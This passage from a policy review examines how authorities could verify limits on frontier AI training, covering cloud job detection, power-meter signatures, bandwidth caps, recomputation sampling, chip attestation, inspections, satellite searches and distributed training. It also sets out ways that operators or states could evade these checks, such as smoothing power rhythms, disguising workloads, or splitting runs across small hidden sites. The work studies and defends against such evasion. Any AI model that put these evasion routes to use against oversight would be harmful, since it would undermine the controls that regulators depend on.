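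They argue that detection is probably feasible, but they did not test the method on cloud records, and they note that the public data sets of cloud jobs are not representative of frontier training. They also accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, on the assumption that only a few companies can afford this much computation. That assumption may be too optimistic, because a company that runs a popular chatbot could easily rent more than 3,000 H100s without training anything, and inspectors would still have to check it.

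The method also depends heavily on the identity checks. It adds up jobs by customer, so if nobody knows that two accounts belong to one developer, their totals stay separate. Checks on who ultimately owns each customer, like those in the November rule, reduce this problem. Providers would also have to report to a shared body, since no company sees its competitors' jobs. Seferis and Fist assume fewer than ten providers would need to coordinate. That is reasonable for providers that can host a whole frontier run, but many smaller ones could host part of one.

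Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if the separate parts of a training run hardly needed to communicate. Researchers had already cut communication about 500-fold in experiments, but with small models and only four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic in a frontier run would still be large and regular enough to notice. They also don't claim the method would catch changes to an existing model that take too little computation to stand out, such as removing the safeguards from open weights.

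### Which government can give the orders

A customer check helps only if some government can require the provider to do it. Governments can regulate data centers on their own soil and claim authority over their own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value.

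Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that the United States itself has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. If investment and capacity correspond closely enough to combine the figures, American law could reach that 54 percent plus about half of the remaining 46, or roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity.

This is a rough estimate. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much recent construction, and come from public reports that probably undercount projects in China. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators of projects that make up 36 percent of the investment value. The American share could therefore be anywhere from the estimated 48 percent, if American companies ran none of those projects, to 84 percent, if they ran all of them.

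A legal claim over a data center abroad also doesn't guarantee control of it. The host country may forbid the operator to hand over customer records that the US government demands, and the operator then has to break one country's law or the other's. The US government would have the best chance of enforcing its rules at data centers that American companies run in friendly countries, and little chance at one in China that a Chinese company runs on Chinese chips.

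## Checking what declared data centers are doing

Registries and customer records show which company controls the chips in a data center. To find out whether that company is obeying a training rule, an authority also needs evidence of what the chips are computing. Most proposals have the operator declare what work it did over some period, then give the authority ways to check the declaration.

How closely the authority must inspect a data center depends on the rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could temporarily pause development by making companies spend all their computation on running models for outside customers. Any large training run would then be a violation, so an inspector would mostly need to tell training from inference. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a finer rule, under which companies would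 regularly disclose how they divide their computation, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and shift computation away from making models more capable. In their sample disclosure, 64 percent goes to research on capabilities and 4 percent to other research. Both kinds of research can use the same chips in the same way, so the auditor would need to see code or records to tell them apart.

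Authorities may also want to check other claims, such as whether a developer ran particular safety tests and what people use a finished model for. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, includes both. No single method covers all these claims. The least intrusive methods take measurements outside the computers, and the most intrusive put devices or people among them.

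### Power meters

During training, a data center's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm because the chips work in steps that last about a second. In each step they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and they all wait for the slowest chip. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive at random. Grid engineers see the same difference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load near full power that can drop to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a study of cloud servers in which the synchronized peaks of training left about 3 percent of the power supply spare, compared with 21 percent for inference.

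The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts, however, because an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore allows for drift. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, it caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of recordings without training. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

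A false alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for routine use, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings and each honest data center would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers' results for a full day of readings use a stricter limit of 0.1 percent.

An inspector needs only a meter, which can be clamped around the cable that feeds the building without opening a server or seeing any code. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because one that reports once a second would miss the rhythm in the power draw.

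The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers have tested the detector only on simulated power data, not at a real facility. They note that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter would smooth out the rhythm, so inspectors would need to know what equipment is behind the meter. They also note that other machinery with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

Measuring closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. The same paper describes two other 2026 experiments. A fast probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from inference and from ordinary computing with 97 percent accuracy. Readings from the chips' own sensors identified training 98.2 percent of the time, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time for the hardest workloads when someone disguised them. The second method also relies on sensors in machines the operator controls.

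Even a perfect classifier would miss some of the computation that goes into training, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, in which a model produces attempts at a task. The European Commission usually counts computation used to generate training data toward a model's total, but a power meter would correctly show that work as inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pretraining for now and accepts that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference too.

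### Limits on the network

Training also requires the chips to exchange far more data than inference does. An authority could measure this traffic, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes restricting it as especially promising. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128. Connections within a group would stay fast, but each group's connection to the outside would carry only enough data for text inputs and outputs.

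Suppose each group can send 1 megabyte, or very roughly 250,000 tokens, a second. Training a model with 200 billion parameters across several groups in the ordinary way would require each group to share an update for every parameter at every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 400 gigabytes, which would take more than four and a half days to send. If developers could cut the traffic 500-fold, as researchers have done with small models, the average wait would still be about 13 minutes for a step that normally takes about a second.

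A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 35 percent utilization, it would take about seven years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only eight and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. So this limit would do much more to enforce a high threshold than a low one.

An authority could probably introduce the bandwidth limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without access to anyone's code. Inspectors would need to check the cabling and keep monitoring it. The limit would also be awkward for companies whose models produce video, because video takes far more bandwidth than text and a wider connection would weaken the check.

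### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so the authority can compare the traffic with the work the operator declared. The authority learns much more from this than from a count of how much data moved, because the traffic includes parts of the model and can include the programs the chips run.

Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The operator would have to check that the taps don't leak its model, and the authority would have to check that nobody has altered them. One family of designs, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it talks to, and its enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

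In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the hardware in less than two years. According to Baker and colleagues, both the hardware and the analysis are unfinished. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the workload its operator claimed.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

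With recomputation, an authority repeats part of the declared work to see whether it gets the same result. For a training run, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals and keeps the data and code it used between saves. It gives the authority a hash of each saved copy before learning which parts of the run will be checked, so it can't rewrite the copies afterward. The authority then picks segments at random, reruns each from its starting weights and compares the outcome with the weights the operator saved at the end of that segment.

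A fairly small sample is enough to catch substantial cheating. Suppose that 1 percent of the declared segments are false. Each random pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on an honest one, so the probability that 300 picks include at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment in a training run, the authority needs to check a random sample whose size is about three divided by the share of segments that are false. That is 300 segments if 1 percent are false and 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. In the second case, checking only 300 would find a false segment 26 percent of the time. These figures are nearly the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million.

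The cost depends on how many segments the operator divides the run into. A run of 10^25 FLOP occupies 3,300 H100s for 100 days. If it has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them means redoing 3 percent of the work, for which the authority needs about 100 H100s for 100 days. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 each, those chips cost about $3 million, excluding the building and staff. With 100,000 segments, ten chips would be enough, but the operator would have to save ten times as many copies of the weights. Those copies would take up about 40 petabytes for a model with 200 billion parameters, and resuming training from a saved point usually requires other data as well.

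Even a 1 percent cheating rate can be significant in a large data center. In a facility with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the work over 100 days is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. Authorities therefore need larger samples at larger sites.

Comparing a rerun with the original training run is hard because the two rarely match exactly, even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The authority has to allow some difference, and a dishonest operator can try to hide changes within it. Baker and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how to recognize code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

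Inference is similarly hard to check because a model's answers could carry hidden data out of the building. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers how to be confident that declared inference doesn't conceal substantial training. Its author would want at least one of three things: proof that more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory is accounted for, memory wipes every few minutes so that a hidden run keeps losing its progress, or reruns strict enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets.

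Anyone who reruns a data center's work to check it also needs the model, the data and the code. A national regulator could build a secure data center for this, though keeping all that material in one place would make it a target for theft. Two rival states would need a facility that both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as hard to achieve.

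### Work missing from the declaration

Recomputation tests only what the operator declared. If a company uses 90,000 chips for honest work and 10,000 for a secret training run, and declares only the first 90,000, every segment in the sample will match. The 95 percent figure then does not apply to the secret run.

To find undeclared work, the authority has to add up the data center's computation, a method researchers call compute accounting. It multiplies the number of chips in the building by the hours they were available, then subtracts the chip-hours the declared work should have taken. The operator passes if too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

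Checking whether the declared work accounts for a data center's chip time depends on knowing how fast the chips normally work. Suppose that 100,000 H100s run for 100 days and the authority can estimate the chip time needed for the declared work to within 5 percent. That margin equals 5,000 chips running for 100 days, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 35 percent utilization. So in a very large data center, an undeclared run above the EU threshold could fit inside that margin. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of normal utilization and the corresponding power use among the problems that still need research.

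A power meter helps check one common explanation for unused time, that the chips were idle or under repair. At one kilowatt per chip, 10,000 busy chips draw about 10 megawatts. If idle chips draw 20 to 25 percent of that, power use should fall by at least 7.5 megawatts when all 10,000 are idle.

### Signed reports from the chips

A chip can also produce a record of its activity, and some of the features this requires are already common. Secure boot makes a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature. Confidential Computing lets a chip work in memory that the machine's owner can't read, and lets it sign a statement of which code it loaded. An authority could ask for a signed log of all the chip's activity and check it without visiting the data center. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

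Sealed memory could also let a tester evaluate a developer's model without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. The two would agree on an evaluation program, run it on the model inside the sealed memory and both receive the score. This would help establish that the tester examined the same model that the developer trained or deployed.

A hostile operator has the chips in its own building, with time and equipment to attack them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Insecure chips may need replacing, which would be slow and expensive with millions already in use. The authority also has to trust the company that designed the chip, and the Chinese government has reason to doubt a signature from an American company. Baker and colleagues want methods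 for confirming that a finished chip matches a published design, but these are still at the research stage.

Even if a truthful log identifies exactly which program a chip ran, someone still has to work out whether that program trains a model. An operator can make this difficult by disguising the program's purpose.

### Inspectors in the building

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* holds that governments could start physical inspections immediately, without new technology, if the inspected side let them in. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras to check that none leave, and compare what they see with the declaration. The paper also argues that such access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

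Resident inspectors, who work at a site permanently, can protect meters and taps from tampering and notice when operators move equipment. They are expensive and may grow too friendly with the people they watch. Challenge inspectors arrive at short notice, usually because something looks wrong. Arms control treaties have also relied on visits, and governments have argued at length over how much notice to give.

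Random visits are likely to coincide with a long training run. If inspectors have a one in thirty chance of visiting on any given day, they have a 97 percent chance of visiting at least once during a 100-day run. But the machines look the same whether they are training a model or serving customers, so inspectors also have to check which jobs are running.

Temporary access to code would also make the meters more accurate. If inspectors can watch the operator run known training and inference workloads on its own machines, they can record the readings from each as a reference for that site. They can also interview staff members separately and look for contradictions, which may be quicker than any measurement if several people know about a violation.

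### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues group these approaches into six layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could complete all four of their checks, covering both declared and undeclared work, without help from the other layers.

| Layer | What it can contribute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A signed log of each chip's activity | Untrusted suppliers and older, insecure chips |
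| Network taps | A copy of the traffic between chips | No proven way to match the traffic to a declaration |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A total to compare with recomputed work | Trusted data centers for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports of any kind of violation | Few or loyal accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Accomplices who lie well |
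| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without permission | Other countries can't easily check it |

Using several layers of checks is attractive because one layer can catch a violation that the others miss. If each of three layers has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6^3, or 78 percent. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 40 percent. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, since a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both.

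The layers also differ greatly in how ready they are. Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation. Engineers could retrofit meters and some taps to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. They recommend running pilot programs and having independent experts try to defeat the proposed measures. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. It makes sense to do this work before an agreement, because negotiators can't promise untested checks.

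Baker and colleagues designed all six layers only for large-scale work, and the sampling and sensors would struggle to distinguish a small violation from ordinary error. On-chip features and network taps, however, might also cover small deployments of advanced models.

### Chips that can't train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" that would avoid much of this checking. As two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict operations that training requires. The pause could last about ten years, and people would keep using existing models during that time.

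The proposal addresses a problem with any long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would stop advancing AI from 2035 to 2040, count each other's chips and train models only in audited clusters. Even if both sides comply, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret effort would catch up with the frozen frontier faster as time passes. If a country's stock doubles every year, a hidden run that needs 10 percent of its chips at the start would need only about 0.3 percent five years later. To keep a 95 percent chance of finding a false segment at those rates, inspectors would have to check nearly 1,000 segments instead of about 30. This growth would matter much less if none of the new chips could train models.

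How strictly a chip limits its owner depends on what the factory builds in. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip designed around one model architecture, with replaceable weights. The owner can't program it for other work but can load any model with that architecture, including one that no authority has approved. The company Taalas builds the weights into the silicon as well. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), its first chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and all but minor changes to the model require a new chip. The chip maker AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas.

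Fithian, Holliday and an economist on the project acknowledge in Mint that rapid turnover in models has limited the appeal of chips built to run a single model. They argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive because a chip for an approved model would stay useful for longer. This is plausible, but Taalas's current chip is limited evidence for frontier models, because a model with a trillion parameters is 125 times the size of the one on that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that inference-only chips were one to four years away, and warned that owners might be able to adapt some inference chips for training.

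The proposal assumes that the United States and China would both want the pause if each could verify the other's compliance. It also assumes that governments would control the few companies that supply chip factories, inspect the factories closely enough to know which kind of chip they make, and take a thorough census of existing chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to make existing chips easy to trace, since a business that hides $10 million of equipment gives up large deductions. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary company but less so for a government project that pays no tax.

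Until the old chips wear out or their owners retire them, inspectors will still need the other methods in this section. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced chips, so a census that missed 1 percent would miss about 200,000. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The missed chips could in principle be enough for such a run, although they would probably be of mixed ages and scattered among many owners.

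Fithian argues that the scale of a violation would help inspectors catch it, because nobody can easily pass off 100,000 chips as doing something else for months. This holds if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model well beyond Astra, but stopping all dangerous models may require detecting far smaller runs. Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1 corresponds to about 1,300 H100s for 100 days. The Mint article accepts that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, and suggests that each side would refrain from cheating partly for fear of ending the agreement.

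People who comply would also face drawbacks. The researchers warn that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. Scientists who need to train models would have to apply to internationally governed sites that keep training-capable chips for declared research. Chips with built-in weights would make a flawed model hard to fix. After the June 2026 bypass, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of Fable 5, but a flaw in the weights of a hardwired model would remain until someone replaced the chip.

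### Secrets, surveillance and trust

Inspection can expose information that developers have good reason to protect. A competitor who obtained a company's weights would have its model, and the training code would show how to make the next one. Power meters reveal very little of this, but taps and recomputation could reveal all of it. Their designers therefore want the sensitive material to stay inside sealed devices or a jointly guarded data center, so that only the result of the check leaves. Each arrangement adds another machine that someone has to examine and trust. Careless checks could also make the world less safe, since someone who stole a dangerous model from the inspectors could use it without reporting to anyone.

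The public has more to lose if authorities monitor inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) would ban large training runs but leave the use of existing models unrestricted, on the grounds that today's models aren't catastrophically dangerous. If models that dangerous did exist, it would require monitoring of their use, including on small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how such monitoring could work under a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Automated classifiers would read users' prompts, the models' answers and their use of tools. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the authority would have high confidence in compliance only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

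People tell chatbots about their health, work and politics. A government with access to those conversations could repurpose a classifier meant to detect AI research to look for dissidents, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only very large uses of chips, which avoids much of this danger but leaves smaller harmful uses unmonitored. They also urge caution with devices that can shut chips down as well as observe them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

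Less intrusive checks usually rely more on the operator, because company records, chip sensors and reports of idle time all come from the operator. A meter on the supply cable is an exception, since the authority can own it and the operator doesn't have to disclose any code. It makes sense for an authority to start with the meter and ask for more access only when the readings don't match the declaration. Operators would have to agree to this extra access in advance, because a company or state hiding a training run has no reason to agree later.

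## Looking for undeclared data centers and training runs

If a developer or a state doesn't declare its chips, the authority has to find them before it can check them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the authority tracked every new chip perfectly, it would need to search only once, when the rule took effect, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterward. Tracking is far from perfect, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, so for now the authority has to keep searching.

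### How researchers find data centers

Epoch AI publishes the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a map and database of large AI data centers. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the computing capacity that chip companies had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 the share was about 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the capacity outside the database is not necessarily hidden.

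The search usually starts with company announcements, local news, social media posts and other databases, which may name only a town or a county. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

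From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

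Permits give some of the details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many local governments publish these permits online, but others don't, and practice varies even more between countries. Plans also change after a company files them. FAS compared official announcements with satellite images of one data center in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. An authority should therefore use images to check what companies say, even about sites they have declared.

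Satellite images are affordable for a government. FAS puts commercial prices at between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging the whole country once would cost about $5 million for Malaysia and almost $150 million for China. Free satellite images are less detailed but still show land clearing and new buildings, so analysts can use them to decide where to buy better ones.

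Epoch AI's results come mostly from companies that announced their projects, applied for permits and built in the open. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together have a lot of computing capacity.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI uses this formula:

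IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, analysts measure its floor space and its fans, then apply relationships that Epoch AI derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

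A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, had an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, based on a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The number of chips follows from the IT power. Epoch AI usually multiplies a chip's own power draw by about 1.74 to allow for the servers and network around it. If each chip draws one kilowatt, 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 chips.

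Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so the building in this example probably holds between 41,000 and 80,000 chips. Judging by product specifications, the error could be larger, because a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare its predictions with another estimate, they were 77 to 118 percent of that estimate. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit those estimates, so errors at new sites may well be larger.

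The method can also fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

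FAS notes that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected in late 2024 that satellite images show little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch AI's results largely answer the point about power. But Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought, which wouldn't work for an owner whose purchases are secret.

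### Smaller sites are much harder to find

The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how the evidence weakens for smaller sites, assuming nobody is trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Who else uses power like this | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | Large cryptocurrency mines | Good |
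| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | Factories, large hospitals, university campuses | Mostly good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hotel or supermarket | Hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses | Close to none |

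A data center with 10,000 H100s is easier to spot than one with 1,000 because of its cooling. The type of cooling tower used at the larger site makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is a good reason to look closer. The smaller site, at 1 megawatt, can use the same air-cooled units as an office.

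Small undeclared data centers are a serious problem for low compute thresholds. A site with 1,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 11 months.

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that sorts images, on satellite pictures of data centers. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true boundary could be well below 10. Four sites are also too few to show that small ones can't be found, because a classifier that normally recognized half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

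Even a classifier that is rarely wrong can produce far more false alarms than real finds. If the authority runs one on a million buildings and it wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, perhaps to find a single real site.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this analysis, and that more effort or intelligence agencies' methods might find smaller sites. They barely examined deliberate hiding, which they call under-investigated. They think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. The table is therefore much better evidence about a company that failed to register than about a government that planned from the start to hide.

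### Power records and other sensors

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some hours than at others, while a data center draws roughly the same amount day and night. An electricity company can therefore search its records for customers with a large, constant load. The list will also include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

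The list is most useful when combined with the images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts around the clock is worth a visit, and so is a small building with a row of cooling towers. The authority can first remove every registered data center from the list. At the remaining sites, the electricity company could probably fit a meter that takes more frequent readings to the supply line and look for the rhythm of training described in the previous section, without entering the building.

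A foreign government can withhold these records or power a site off the public grid. Satellites can photograph a site without the government's permission, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten recommend them as the first filter. Aircraft and drones give sharper pictures but have to fly over the country. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise must be close to the site, so they can't search a whole country, but they can help confirm a suspected site, especially an underground one. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a large training run in a single building, because the heavy data traffic between the chips stays inside.

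### Following the paperwork

Purchase records can reveal quantities of chips too small for satellites to find. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. According to its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American AI chips in that time, worth about $1.7 million, often in large orders that included many other products. In another investigation, C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

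At about $31,000 a chip, these shipments contained only some 430 chips, while Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling to China is 660,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS was looking for examples and patterns and did not try to count every chip. Attempts at a fuller count from public sources have also fallen well short. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems worldwide and estimates that these were 10 to 20 percent of the total.

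Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. They think a thorough search would leave about a million of the chips made so far unaccounted for. That limit is too high to rule out much, although a million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power and would be extremely hard to miss. Informants, discussed in a later section, may do more to narrow the range.

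### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also split a training run across sites that are each too small to register. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware for distributed training under proposed registration limits would cost about $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26.

The first tenfold increase in computation multiplies the cost by about 20, and the second multiplies it by more than 120. Distributed training is therefore a much bigger threat to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, than to a rule at California's threshold of 10^26. Rahman's figures are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the smallest amount in the estimate. Rahman, who works at MIRI, describes the values above 10^26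 as substantially uncertain. The estimate covers only hardware, so staff, premises and data would add to the cost.

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
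| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry works well against distributed training because a distributed run needs more chips than the same run in one building. A registry that covers most of the world's chips leaves few unregistered ones to collect. Location checks would also give the authority the location of each site, and if thousands of chips stopped responding at about the same time, that would itself be a warning. But many older chips can't perform these checks, even with an upgrade, and this gap will last until they wear out.

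The limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty counted only computing power. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory restricts the size of the model that a site can train. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a violation at 10^25 FLOP by about half, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) claims that it nearly doubles the cost at the scale of leading models. Violators would also need about five times as many sites. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers stay well below the memory limit, so few honest owners would have to register because of it.

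An operation spread over more sites needs more purchases, leases and technicians, which gives inspectors more to find, and any technician could report it. Evidence at one site, such as invoices or network settings, may lead to the others. Rahman advises inspecting several suspected sites at the same time, because a modern distributed run can continue after losing one. The United States and Russia set a precedent for visits at short notice by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022.

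Investigators can also track spending. An authority could look for buyers who split large chip purchases into small orders to avoid scrutiny, and audit organizations whose orders add up to a large stock. This should work well against a private company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, but a purchase of $1.6 million would hardly stand out.

MIRI concludes that these measures together make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That is convincing at 10^26 FLOP, which would require billions of dollars and a large workforce, but much less so at MIRI's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, where a handful of people could run the operation. Rahman also rates none of the six measures as highly effective against a state.

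### How large could a secret project be?

The most detailed public estimates of hidden computing capacity come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of recommended government policy published in July 2026. In its main plan, the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips, move them to data centers that both sides can audit, and control where new ones go. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, summarizes the estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By his summary, the two governments could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them in enormous data centers and the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. A project that used the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military or strategic advantage.

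Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, similarly report that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that countries could declare.

The scenario also estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) if it began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced it competently. In one branch of the story, a hidden project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent.

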